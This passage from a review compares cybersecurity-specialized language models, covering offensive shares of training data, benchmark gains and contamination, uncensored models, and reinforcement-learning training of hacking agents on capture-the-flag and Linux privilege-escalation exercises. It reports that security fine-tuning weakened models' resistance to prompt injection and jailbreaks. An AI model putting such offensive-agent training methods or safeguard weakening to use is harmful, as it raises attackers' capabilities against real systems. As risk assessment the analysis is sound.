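RedSage comes closest to reporting how much of its security text describes attacks. It sorts RedSage-Seed into knowledge, skills and tools, and the skills category is entirely offensive material.

| Source in the offensive category | Documents | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Articles, a site of ethical hacking tutorials | 1,384 | 19.3 |
| Worked solutions to capture-the-flag exercises | 596 | 11.0 |
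| Null Byte, another tutorial site | 1,002 | 4.4 |
| Collections of offensive tricks | 1,050 | 3.1 |
| Total | 4,032 | 37.8 |

The labelled offensive text makes up 25% of the 149.8 million tokens in RedSage-Seed, or 29% if the 6.3 million tokens of documentation from Kali, a version of Linux for penetration testers, are included. But RedSage-Seed is only about 1% of the model's continued pretraining data, so the labelled offensive text is about 0.3% of the total. The real share is higher by an unknown amount, because the team did not label the billions of tokens from the web, which must also contain descriptions of attacks.

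Each synthetic conversation takes the label of its source, but its content does not always match that label. *RedSage* prints the instructions for the model that wrote the conversations. These instructions require it to cover each step of any attack it describes, from discovery to what follows the break-in, and to include code or configuration examples when it describes a defence. An offensive tutorial can therefore become a lesson on protection, and a neutral manual page can become a lesson on network scanning, which administrators use to keep an inventory and intruders use to find targets. About 15% of the conversations, by tokens, came from the offensive category.

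Primus shows how far the answer depends on the definition. Yu and colleagues list their chosen sources by type, which allows three counts:

- The entries on campaigns, groups of intruders, malicious programs and attackers' tools amount to about 1.5 million of the 190.9 million tokens, or 0.8%.
- Adding the pages from MITRE raises the share to 2%.
- Adding the vulnerability records raises it to 53%.

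It is debatable whether a vulnerability record describes an attack. The MediaWiki record identifies a weak point and the kind of information an attacker could get from it, but gives no working method of attack. Like the credential-dumping page, it is useful to both administrators and attackers.

A developer can also collect text from attackers and still train a model on defensive tasks. Some of the material in Primus comes from underground forums where criminals talk and from honeypots, which are decoy computers that record how intruders attack them. But the security tasks in Trend Micro's small fine-tuning set are all defensive, such as explaining an alarm, analysing a suspicious command and correcting an insecure cloud configuration.

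One of Dream's selection rules favoured text about attacks, though Dream did not divide its library into attack and defence. Dream used a language model to score 7,916 blog posts for relevance to threat intelligence and kept 2,995 of them. *MiST* says the aim was to keep concrete accounts of threats, attackers' behaviour and real incidents over "high-level or purely defensive commentary".

*VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language security model and lists its attack sources. The corpus of about 170 million tokens includes 87,998 vulnerability records, 2,385 translated entries from ExploitDB (a public archive of exploits), and documentation from 18 repositories of penetration-testing tools. The ExploitDB entries are much closer to usable attacks than the vulnerability records, but the corpus has about 37 vulnerability records for every ExploitDB entry.

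The published descriptions of most of the other models, including those from Cisco, Google and the makers of WhiteRabbitNeo, contain too little detail for even a rough count.

The most purely offensive training sets are small and are used in later stages of training. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* lists several. CTF-Dojo has 486 recorded attempts at capture-the-flag exercises, PrivEsc-LLM has 1,000 recorded sessions in which a model gains higher privileges on a Linux machine, and Cyber-Zero has 9,464 simulated sessions that a language model generated from published solutions. Pentest-R1 has about 14,000 steps from more than 500 expert walkthroughs. These sets teach a model to act through tools, and a team can assemble one without crawling the web. Filtering a base model's pretraining data does not stop others from later training the model on these sets, unless its developer also prevents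 retraining.

### What users of a hacking tool ask for

*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* presents a different kind of corpus, made up of session records from a free program that lets a language model carry out security tasks. Alias Robotics, the Spanish security company that distributes the program, receives these records unless the user opts out. Between March 2025 and May 2026, the company collected 230,935 sessions, with about 26 million user prompts.

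Alias Robotics ran four automatic rules over every prompt. The rules marked 36.4% as offensive, 20.1% as showing explicit intent to attack, 27.5% as business or integration work, and 4.4% as defensive. A prompt can fall into several classes, so the first two figures cannot be added. Of the prompts with explicit intent to attack, the company classed 45.4% as exploitation and 35.5% as reconnaissance, the search for targets and weak points.

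The large gap between 36.4% and 4.4% does not represent security work in general, because people download this program largely to test systems, and analysts who watch for intruders mostly use other software. The rules are also crude. The same source counts 20.8 million occurrences of the word "flag" as a sign of capture-the-flag exercises, although programmers also call command options "flags". "Explicit attacker intent" means only that a prompt matched a pattern, and an authorized tester's prompt can match it too.

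Unlike web pages, however, the corpus records what people tried, which commands failed and what they did next, often on real targets. Only about 0.7% of the web addresses that Alias Robotics classified belong to training platforms, while internal test networks, banks, telephone companies and government sites account for much of the rest. Users also pasted in live passwords and the names of working servers. The company gives access only to partner organizations and selected customers, whereas RedSage's corpus is available to everyone.

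### How much of the added text is new to the model?

Developers of security-specialized models add security text to a model that was already trained on a great deal of it. That earlier amount can be estimated for RedSage, which started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects.

RedSage's classifier found 89.8 billion security tokens in about 15 trillion tokens of web text, which is 0.6%. If the same share held for Qwen3's training data, then:

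36 trillion × 0.6% ≈ 215 billion tokens

RedSage's web search added 11.7 billion security tokens, about 5% as many as its base model's training data already contained.

The table applies the same calculation, with the 0.6% share, to all four models. Foundation-Sec and Primus started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens according to *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025).

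| Model | Security tokens the starting model had probably met | Tokens added | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 90 billion | 5.1 billion | 6% |
| RedSage | 215 billion | 11.7 billion, including some general text | 5% |
| Primus | 90 billion | 2.8 billion | 3% |
| MiST-8B | 215 billion | 0.9 billion | 0.4% |

If Cisco's later figure of 8 billion tokens is right, the addition for Foundation-Sec rises to 9%.

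These estimates rest on several assumptions, the first being that Qwen3's training data resembled FineWeb. FineWeb contains only English web text, but Alibaba also used text in many other languages and trillions of tokens from PDF-like documents. Technical documents might raise the share of security text, while a large amount of ordinary text in other languages might lower it. Alibaba also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by field, educational value and safety, and could have used the labels to give security text more or less weight. These labels would also make filtering by subject much easier.

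The estimate also relies on RedSage's classifier, and *RedSage* gives inconsistent figures for FineWeb. It puts the size at 15 trillion tokens in one place and 17.2 trillion in another, and the security share at either 0.52% or 0.77%. Depending on the share, Qwen3's training data would have contained 187 to 277 billion security tokens, and the added text would equal 4% to 6% of that.

Trend Micro's stricter classifier makes a bigger difference. It accepted 15.3 billion of 15 trillion tokens, or 0.1%. At that share, Qwen3 would have been trained on about 37 billion security tokens, and RedSage's web text would add nearly a third more. That estimate is too high because the stricter classifier would also reject much of RedSage's text, and a fair comparison must apply the same definition to both.

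Finally, the calculation counts tokens rather than distinct facts, so 40 copies of the same news story count 40 times. Both the base model's web text and the added text contain repetition, but RedSage's makers removed near-duplicates across all the crawls, so their 11.7 billion tokens probably hold more distinct information per token than the base model's web text. They also kept the most recent pages, which would include flaws and incidents that were rare or absent in the base model's training data.

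Even with these cautions, the estimate supports the conclusion that the makers of these models mostly raised the proportion of security text late in training, for starting models that had already seen some. By the 0.6% estimate, about one token in 170 of Qwen3's pretraining was security text. The proportion was about three in four in RedSage's continued pretraining and more than nine in ten in MiST's mid-training.

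Adding security text late in training helps because training adjusts the weights to fit the current text, which can partly undo earlier learning. A fact that appears a few times in the middle of 36 trillion tokens is followed by a great deal of unrelated text, while security text at the end is followed only by the much smaller instruction stage, which includes more security examples. *MiST* cites earlier evidence that adapting a model often exposes or redirects knowledge it already has. Dream's recipe, which uses many rewordings of a small library, depends heavily on this.

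By the same numbers, removing security text would also be difficult. RedSage's classifier missed about 10% of the security articles in its test. A developer who used it unchanged to clean Qwen3's training data would leave behind roughly 20 billion tokens of security text, nearly twice as much as RedSage's makers later added. The missed pages would probably be the less obvious ones. A stricter setting would catch more of them but would also remove more harmless text.

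If a developer did remove nearly all security text from a model's training data, and a team then trained the model on RedSage's published corpus, those 11.7 billion tokens would be most of what it had ever read about security. For Qwen3, they added 5% to what it had already read. None of the four models in the table started from a base model known to have had its security text removed, so the sizes of their corpora show how much text it takes to sharpen existing knowledge, but not how much it would take to teach that knowledge from the beginning.

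## Do specialized models know more than general ones?

The makers of security-specialized models usually test them with multiple-choice questions. These models tend to score higher than the general-purpose models they are built from, but often by only a few points, and much of the gain comes from questions about public catalogues of flaws and attack techniques. Starting from a stronger general model can raise the score more than training a weaker one on security text.

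### What the tests ask

Most teams use CTIBench, a test of threat intelligence. Its 2,500 multiple-choice questions cover subjects including MITRE's catalogues, US government standards and data-protection law. A separate task gives the model a description of a known flaw and asks for the matching number in CWE, MITRE's list of weakness types. One example that Kassianik and colleagues print describes a web program with an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip database commands into a request. The right answer is CWE-89. The description names the weakness, so the model needs to know little more than its number, though other descriptions give fewer hints.

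GPT-3.5 wrote CyberMetric's questions from standards, research papers and books, and human experts spent more than 200 hours checking them. SecBench takes many of its questions from a contest among security experts. Developers also run MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects from history to physics, to see whether specialization has damaged a model's other knowledge.

A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so testers put a few solved examples before each question. Kassianik and colleagues used five, ran each test ten times with different examples, and averaged the scores.

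### Foundation-Sec-8B and its parent

The table gives Cisco's results in per cent. It includes two versions of WhiteRabbitNeo, the uncensored model for penetration testers.

| Model | Threat-intelligence questions | Matching flaws to weakness types | CyberMetric | SecBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3 | 63.0 | 84.8 | 73.5 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 66.2 | 72.0 | 84.8 | 72.3 |
| WhiteRabbitNeo-V2 8B | 62.9 | 63.1 | 84.6 | 73.8 |
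| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.8 | 70.9 | 91.8 | 83.2 |
| WhiteRabbitNeo-V2 70B | 68.0 | 71.1 | 91.7 | 83.6 |

Cisco's added training text helped most with matching flaws to weakness types. Foundation-Sec-8B gained nine points on that task and scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost nine times as many weights. It gained about four points on the threat-intelligence questions and none on CyberMetric. Its small loss on SecBench is about as large as the variation between runs. Its MMLU score fell from 61.7% to 59.3%, which Cisco calls consistent with earlier research on continued pretraining.

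*RedSage* later tested both models with its own software. Foundation-Sec-8B again beat its parent by almost ten points at matching flaws to weakness types, but by only 1.3 points on the threat-intelligence questions, and it scored nearly three points lower than its parent on SecBench. The gain in matching flaws therefore seems solid, and the gain on threat-intelligence questions less so.

The contrast is sharper for the instruction-following version. Weerawardhena and colleagues report that it beat Meta's instruction-following Llama by 13.4 points at matching flaws to MITRE's weakness categories and by 2.7 on threat intelligence, but did slightly worse on the other four security tests. It scored 60.2% on MMLU, against Llama's 67.9%. Cisco's corpus seems to have taught the model MITRE's categories much better than it taught security in general.

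### Base-model strength against added data

The RedSage team's test, RedSage-Bench, comes closest to testing knowledge of attacks. Two open models, with 70 and 72 billion weights, wrote and checked its 30,000 multiple-choice questions. A third of the questions cover offensive skills and come from the hacking tutorials and worked exercises in RedSage-Seed, the team's curated collection. The next table shows the accuracy of base models on the offensive questions, on the whole of RedSage-Bench, and on nine security tests by other groups.

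| Model | Offensive skills | All of RedSage-Bench | Nine outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.78 | 78.02 | 75.44 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 83.68 | 78.51 | 76.90 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 88.23 | 84.24 | 80.81 |
| Qwen3 plus web text | 88.81 | 84.86 | 82.66 |
| Qwen3 plus curated text | 88.82 | 85.21 | 84.45 |
| Qwen3 plus both (RedSage-Base) | 88.72 | 85.05 | 84.56 |

On the offensive questions, Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B beat its parent, Llama 3.1, by 0.9 points, and RedSage-Base beat its parent, Qwen3-8B-Base, by 0.5. The difference between the two parents was larger. Qwen3-8B-Base beat Llama 3.1 by 5.45 points, six times the gain from Cisco's additional training text, and beat Foundation-Sec-8B by about 4.6 points without any extra security training. Both parents have about eight billion weights, but Alibaba released Qwen3 later and trained it on more than twice as much text. The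 RedSage team also concludes that the choice of base model matters a great deal.

The half-point gain is surprisingly small, given that RedSage-Base had trained on the documents the questions came from. The team removed training conversations that closely resembled a test question but kept the source documents in continued pretraining. Qwen3 may already have learned most of what they contain. The test may also be too easy to show a larger gain, since a model that already answers 88% correctly has little room to improve, and some of the remaining questions may have wrong answer keys.

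The nine outside tests separate the effects of the two kinds of text more clearly. Training on the web text raised the average by 1.85 points, training on the much smaller curated collection raised it by 3.64, and training on both raised it by 3.75. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* describes a similar result by another group, whose 70-billion-weight Llama, trained on a curated corpus of only 126 million words, outscored larger specialized models trained on roughly twenty times as much text.

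Two of the nine tests account for four-fifths of RedSage-Base's average gain. Its score rose from 63.5% to 78.4% on matching flaws to weakness types, and from 75.05% to 87.2% on true-or-false statements about known flaws. Both tests rely on the kind of vulnerability catalogue that the team had selected for training, and the web text alone helped much less with them. On SecBench, the model's score fell by about a point.

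### Gains after instruction training

RedSage's advantage looks larger after supervised fine-tuning. The instruction-following RedSage beat Alibaba's instruction-following Qwen3-8B by 3.88 points on RedSage-Bench and by 5.59 points on the outside tests. On the offensive questions, it scored 89.06%, compared with 86.16% for Qwen3-8B.

RedSage's fine-tuned model leads Qwen3 by 2.9 points on the offensive questions partly because Alibaba's instruction training lowered Qwen3's score. The base model got 88.23%, only 0.83 points below RedSage, and the rest of the gap comes from Qwen3's decline. The size of that decline is uncertain because the RedSage team scored base models and instruction-following models by different rules. Qwen3-8B can also reason at length before answering, but the team switched this off for all such models to make the comparison equal.

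A test outside security supports the same conclusion. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the sensible ending for a short description of an everyday scene. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 79.62%, the instruction-following Qwen3-8B scored 56.70%, and the instruction-following RedSage scored 79.00%. Training on security text cannot explain RedSage's 22-point lead over Qwen3-8B in common sense. The comparison evidently gives RedSage some credit for avoiding the drop in performance that Qwen3-8B suffered relative to its base model.

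GPT-5, a general model that OpenAI released in 2025, beat every specialist in all five categories of RedSage-Bench, scoring 91.43% on the offensive questions and 88.68% overall. RedSage beat GPT-5 on some outside tests, such as matching flaws to weakness types, where its fine-tuned version scored 76.7% to GPT-5's 74.2%. RedSage also matched Qwen3-32B, a general model four times its size, on the offensive questions.

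### Why MiST reports larger gains

*MiST* reports that Dream's 8-billion-weight model averaged 61.7% on 13 security tasks, 13.1 points above Qwen3-8B's 48.6%. The 32-billion-weight version averaged 63.2%, 8.6 points above Qwen3-32B's 54.6%. The gain may be smaller for the larger model simply because the larger Qwen3 had more knowledge to begin with.

Dream compared MiST with Alibaba's instruction-following models, again with long reasoning switched off. As with RedSage, this comparison combines the effect of security text with that of a different instruction stage. Dream separated the two by giving Qwen3-8B-Base the same supervised fine-tuning as MiST without the mid-training. That model averaged 57.6%, while the full recipe, measured at the same stage, reached 62.4%. Mid-training therefore contributed 4.8 points, and the fine-tuning stage put the model nine points above Alibaba's version.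 Those nine points don't come only from better instruction following, because the fine-tuning also included security conversations. Still, the 4.8 points from mid-training are much closer to RedSage's gain of 3.75 over its base model than the headline figures are.

The choice of tasks also affects the average. On one task, where the model must identify the attack technique in a text, Qwen3-8B got 9.4% of the questions right and MiST got 57.3%. This task has only 500 questions but counts as much in the average as one with 3,000. Without it, the 13.1-point gain would be about 10 points. Gains on the other tasks range from 21 points on CTIBench's threat-intelligence questions to less than three on true-or-false statements about known flaws.

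Switching off the long reasoning does not explain all of the gains. Levi and colleagues at IBM allowed Qwen3 to reason before answering and still found average gains of 7 to 14 points for their CyberPal models. But four of their nine tests came from the team's own earlier work. The 8-billion-weight model gained an average of 19.4 points on those four tests and 10.5 on the other five. On CyberMetric, the four CyberPal models scored from about one point below to 1.4 points above their baselines.

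CyberPal and MiST also practised tasks that resemble the tests. IBM built CyberPal's training examples partly from links between catalogue entries, such as the weakness behind a flaw, and one of IBM's own tests is to judge whether two entries are related. For MiST, Dream had a language model explain why a flaw received its labels. Foundation-Sec and RedSage learned mainly from running text in continued pretraining, and this difference probably accounts for part of the gap. Practising similar tasks teaches a model something, but it helps most when the test uses the same categories as the training data.

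### Did the models see the answers?

Test questions can also end up in the training data. Weerawardhena and colleagues found that 83% of CTIBench's questions on matching flaws to weakness types appear word for word in Primus-Reasoning, a set of worked answers from Trend Micro. Trend Micro had said openly that it built the set from CTIBench tasks. A model trained on the set can score well on CTIBench by remembering the answers.

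Dream took several steps to prevent this. Before generating any synthetic text, it deleted the vulnerability records that appear in two CTIBench tasks. It also told the generating model not to write multiple-choice questions, so that MiST would not learn that format. It then discarded every training example that shared 13 consecutive words with a test question, answer or instruction, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The whole process removed about 3.78% of the examples.

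These checks make it unlikely that MiST memorized exact questions. Dream acknowledges that they can't catch reworded questions, and its method produces many rewordings of its source documents. MITRE's catalogues also stayed in the training data, and several of the tests cover them. A high score on those tests would show that MiST learned the catalogues, but not how well it knows the rest of the field.

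Each team also reports that its own 8-billion-weight model beat the other specialized models it tested. RedSage led on its own team's tests, MiST on Dream's, and CyberPal on IBM's. On Dream's 13 tasks, RedSage averaged 56.5%, Foundation-Sec 53.5%, and DeepHat (the renamed WhiteRabbitNeo) 48.4%. In the comparisons described here, no neutral group ran all of these models under the same conditions, so the rankings between specialized models are weaker evidence than each model's comparison with the model it was built from.

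### What uncensoring adds

WhiteRabbitNeo-V2 scored almost exactly the same as Llama in Cisco's tests. Kassianik and colleagues report that its 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions were both built from Llama 3.1, so the table compares each version with the model it was built from. (*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* lists Llama 2 for earlier versions.) The scores differ by at most 0.6 points at either size, and every difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

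These results suggest that the makers changed which questions the model would answer more than they changed its knowledge. This fits the usual method of removing refusals, which adds no facts about computers. But the evidence is indirect. The tests consist of harmless factual questions that the original Llama would also answer, so they don't measure willingness to answer. They also include no requests for exploits, where WhiteRabbitNeo's offensive training might have helped.

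In Cisco's tests, DeepHat V1 7B scored 9.2 points higher than the instruction-following Qwen2.5-7B at matching flaws to weakness types and 5.1 points lower on SecBench. The two models differed by about one point or less on the other four security tests. DeepHat started from the programming version of Qwen2.5, so some of these differences may come from Alibaba's training for code.

### Security training can weaken refusals

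A developer can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) describes fine-tuning seven open-weight models on 54,928 pairs of instructions and answers about security tasks, including malware analysis, imitation phishing messages and flaws that software makers do not yet know about. The models ranged from Microsoft's Phi 3 Mini, with 3.8 billion weights, to Llama 2, with 70 billion. The researchers then tested them with attacks corresponding to the ten leading risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. All seven resisted every kind of attack less well than before fine-tuning.

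*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* cites one result from this experiment. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, fell from 0.95 to 0.15. This would be a serious problem for a model that sorts alarms, because an intruder can write text that ends up in the records the model reads.

Security training does not always make a model more willing to help with attacks. In Dream's tests, Qwen3-8B responded safely to 75.8% of requests for help with attacks from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and Dream's final MiST model responded safely to 85.3%. Weerawardhena and colleagues report that Cisco's instruction-following model, which had only basic safety training, refused or safely answered 92% of 400 harmful requests.

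The training mixtures may explain part of the difference. About three-quarters of the text in Dream's supervised fine-tuning was general instruction data, which can preserve a model's normal responses, while the other experiment used only security examples. The tests also differed, since Dream and Cisco mostly checked whether a model declined a plain request, whereas *CyberLLMInstruct* tested deliberate attempts to break its safeguards. A model could do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. Dream warns that its test does not cover attackers who adapt over several turns or give the model tools.

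### How far recall can stand in for skill

Knowledge tests are good at showing whether a model lacks a subject altogether. Random guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.78% on RedSage's offensive questions before any extra security training. A model can probably answer some of the questions by ruling out implausible options, but a score that far above chance means the general model had learned a good deal about attacks from ordinary training data. The specialized models' small gains therefore do not show how much the same security text would teach a filtered model.

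The scores are less reliable for ranking models, partly because small choices in testing affect them. Kassianik and colleagues considered a version of the SecEval test with over 1,200 English questions, but left it out because models of all sizes did almost equally well. They reported 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and 90% for GPT-4. The RedSage team reported 54% for the same Llama model, probably because it used a larger version of the test, which includes questions with several correct answers.

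Cisco has also changed which tests it relies on. In 2025 it excluded the security section of MMLU because 100 questions were too few for reliable conclusions, and it used the 500-question version of CyberMetric because experts had not checked the larger versions to the same standard. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested the reasoning version of Foundation-Sec on SecEval, the 100 MMLU questions and the 2,000-question version of CyberMetric. On a 100-question test, one answer changes the score by one percentage point, and chance can easily change it by four.

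The tests also cover security unevenly. Weerawardhena and colleagues sorted their questions by subject and found far too many about application security and too few about daily security operations. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a review of security benchmarks, finds that the knowledge tests measure broad security knowledge, not specifically how well models handle an attack. *CyberCertBench* (2026) points out that multiple-choice questions remain popular because they are cheap to run and easy to score. Measuring planning and tool use requires a test environment in which the model acts and the situation changes.

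Recall is also the easiest part of security work to supply with a search tool. Google reported that Sec-Gemini, which looks up current threat data, scored 86.3% on CTIBench's threat-intelligence questions. In the RedSage team's run, GPT-5 scored 76.48% without a search tool. The test set-ups differed, but the gap is large compared with most gains from added training.

IBM's results suggest that specialization helps less when the prompt contains the relevant facts. Levi and colleagues gave models real threat reports and asked them to choose the matching ATT&CK technique. The 8-billion-parameter CyberPal gained 4.25 points on this task, compared with an average of 14.4 on the nine knowledge tests.

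One of Dream's tasks, PrimeVul, is closer to finding flaws. It separately shows the model real C or C++ code with a flaw and the same code after repair, and asks each time whether the code is vulnerable. The model gets credit only if both answers are correct, so random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. MiST's 8-billion-weight model got 10%, or 15% when told to work step by step, and no model in Dream's main comparison exceeded 18%. Models tend to give the same answer for both versions, which earns no credit. Further training on PrimeVul raised MiST's scores to 16.3% and 19.2%, while Qwen3-8B barely improved, so the added knowledge did make the skill easier to learn. But although MiST answered 79.3% of CTIBench's threat-intelligence questions correctly, it still could not reliably tell flawed code from its repair.

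## Do specialized models carry out attacks better?

Several research groups have tried to teach models to hack by having them practise on staged exercises instead of reading more security text. The trained models solve more exercises than they did before, and small models gain the most. The gains shrink when a test differs from the practice material, and some large general-purpose models score as well or better without this training.

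### How a model practises

In an exercise, the model uses the command line of an isolated computer, for up to 20 or 40 rounds in most of these studies. The scaffolding saves a record of the whole attempt, called a session.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that real hacking often gives the same clear signal of success as a capture-the-flag exercise, which makes it unusually well suited to practice. An attacker usually knows at once whether an attack worked, whereas most kinds of office work give no such signal.

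Developers can train a model with supervised fine-tuning on successful sessions, often from a stronger "teacher" model, or with reinforcement learning, where the model attempts the exercises itself.

Most of the studies draw on the same few tests. InterCode-CTF has 100 exercises from a competition for high school students, NYU CTF Bench has 200 from a university competition, and Cybench has 40 from professional competitions. AutoPenBench has 33 penetration-testing tasks, ranging from basic ones to break-ins that exploit known real-world flaws.

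### Learning from recorded sessions

Competitors often publish write-ups that explain how they solved an exercise, but organizers tend to shut the exercise down after the event. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulated attempts at the exercises, using 6,188 write-ups from 543 competitions and two copies of a language model. One copy played the competitor and saw only the task. The other played the computer, read the write-up, and made up the output of each command. It could also give a small hint when the competitor was stuck. The team kept only the attempts that reached the right string, and fine-tuned open models on 9,464 of them.

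The same team later used a real computer instead of a simulated one. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 658 old exercises so that they would run again. Two open-weight models attempted them, and the team trained on 486 of the successful sessions.

The table shows how many exercises Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved before and after each kind of training. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the two studies, which left out 17 exercises that no longer work.

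| Test | Exercises | Before training | After 9,464 simulated sessions | After 486 real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high school) | 91 | 60 | 75 | 76 |
| NYU CTF Bench (university) | 192 | 9 | 26 | 20 |
| Cybench (professional) | 40 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| All | 323 | 71 (22.0%) | 108 (33.4%) | 103 (31.9%) |

Each kind of training raised the number of solved exercises by about half. Training on real sessions worked almost as well as training on simulated ones with a twentieth of the material, at least for this model. For the versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters, training on simulated sessions added 9 to 10 points, compared with 5.6 points for real sessions.

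Most of the solved exercises are at high school level, and even the best of the trained models failed more than four-fifths of the university-level ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2025, solved 39.0% of the same exercises without either kind of training.

### Learning by trial and reward

*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, and applied reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model read each step of an expert's walkthrough and proposed the next command, and a program rewarded it for matching what the expert had done. In the second, it worked on live InterCode-CTF exercises, with small rewards for commands that ran and a large one for finding the hidden string.

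Each stage alone raised the AutoPenBench score from 3.0% to 9.1%. Together they raised it to 24.2% and raised the Cybench score from 7.5% to 15.0%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same walkthroughs did not increase the number of tasks the model solved.

These percentages are based on very few tasks. The model went from solving one task to eight on AutoPenBench and from three to six on Cybench, with three tries at each task. The share of intermediate steps it completed on AutoPenBench rose only from 29.7% to 33.4%, so much of the gain may have come from carrying attacks through to the end.

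*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) presents a program that generates puzzles in which a model has to recover a string hidden with one of 50 kinds of weak encryption. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which could run Python code, for about 250 steps on a single graphics processor. They used only easy puzzles, because the model solved hard ones too rarely to learn from them.

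After training, the model solved 88% of the test puzzles at least once in eight tries, but only 24% in five or more of the eight. The study's text gives the untrained model's score as 35%, but its tables imply 10%. The tables may compare the trained model's results on easy puzzles with the untrained model's on puzzles of all levels, in which case 35% is the fairer baseline.

Part of this improvement had little to do with cryptography. The untrained model often wrote sensible code and then invented an answer without running it. During training, the share of its code that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly within the first 30 steps, and the model learned to give its answer in the required form.

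The most tightly controlled of these experiments is in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026). It tests privilege escalation on Linux, where someone with an ordinary account on a computer tries to gain full control of it. The team wrote programs that create practice machines with ten families of well-known weaknesses, varying the names, passwords and files each time. They trained Qwen3 4B on 2,000 successful sessions from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a strong open-weight model, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They named the result PrivEsc-LLM.

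The test consists of 12 fixed scenarios, with ten runs at each and a limit of 20 rounds. The team kept the scenarios' passwords, file names and programs out of the training machines. Qwen3 4B succeeded in 40.8% of runs before training, 79.2% after learning from the sessions and 93.3% after reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time. (*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* gives 1,000 sessions and 95.8% for PrivEsc-LLM, probably from an earlier version of the study.)

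| Agent | Starting model | Practice | Test | Before | After | How the score counts tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentest-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | About 14,000 expert steps, then live exercises | AutoPenBench | 3.0% | 24.2% | Best of 3 |
| Pentest-R1 | Same | Same | Cybench | 7.5% | 15.0% | Best of 3 |
| Random-Crypto | Llama 3.1 8B | About 250 steps on generated puzzles | Generated puzzles | 10% or 35% | 88% | Best of 8 |
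| PrivEsc-LLM | Qwen3 4B | 2,000 sessions, then generated machines | 12 Linux scenarios | 40.8% | 93.3% | Every run counts |

### Do the gains carry over?

PrivEsc-LLM had practised the types of weakness found in ten of the 12 Linux scenarios. It solved those ten in every run, along with an eleventh that the untrained model could already solve. All eight of its failures in 120 runs came from the twelfth, which involved a type of weakness that Normann and colleagues had deliberately left out of training. They conclude that the skill transfers to new examples of a familiar weakness but not reliably to an unfamiliar one.

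The test also covers only a short part of an intrusion. The attacker is already inside, and every machine has a weakness that leads to full control. The study did not measure whether the model reports weaknesses that do not exist or recognizes when a machine is secure.

Longer reinforcement learning can make a model worse at attacking new machines. As PrivEsc-LLM's training continued, its success rate stayed high on its training machines but fell on unseen ones, especially when the team gave a bonus for finishing in few rounds. After 1,000 steps, success on unseen machines had dropped from 90% to 75%, and the model often tried familiar attacks before looking for any sign that they would work. To avoid this, the team used a version from early in training, chosen with separate practice machines.

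The cryptography training transferred less well. Muzsai and colleagues tested their models on 120 exercises from picoCTF, a competition that covers many areas of security. The version trained without hints had scored 88% on the generated puzzles but solved 8% of the picoCTF exercises, about the same as the untrained model. Two versions trained with hints reached 18%. However, 95 of the exercises came with files that the scaffolding could not handle well, so no version could have scored very high.

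A related worry is that a model trained on recorded sessions learns their format along with the skill. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* describes a study called PIPE, which tested models on general agent tasks after small changes to the tool interface. Models trained on recorded sessions did much worse after the changes, while models without such training remained largely stable. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* recommends rewriting each session in several tool formats, mixing in sessions from other fields, and testing the model with renamed tools.

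The security results above leave this question mostly open. Zhuo and colleagues wrote their simulated sessions in the format of the scaffolding they later used for testing, and Normann and colleagues used the same tools throughout. Normann and colleagues also varied the wording of the instructions, but this barely changed PrivEsc-LLM's success rate (88.3% to 91.7%), while it halved the untrained model's. Pentest-R1 trained on InterCode-CTF and improved on two other tests, which is a little evidence of wider transfer.

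Training on software repair sessions did not help models solve hacking exercises. Zhuo and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained this way, both called SWE-agent-LM. The 32-billion-weight model solved 12.7% of the exercises, compared with 23.2% for an instruction-following Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The 7-billion-weight model solved none because it no longer followed instructions. It solved 16.7% after training on the simulated hacking sessions, so some of that gain must have come from relearning how to take part in an exercise.

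### How much the starting model matters

Strong general-purpose models can often do these tasks without special practice. In the Linux test, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 80.8% of runs, slightly more than Qwen3 4B after supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher model, succeeded in 99.2%. Size alone did not guarantee success, since Qwen3 14B reached only 51.7% and Qwen3 8B at most 30.8%.

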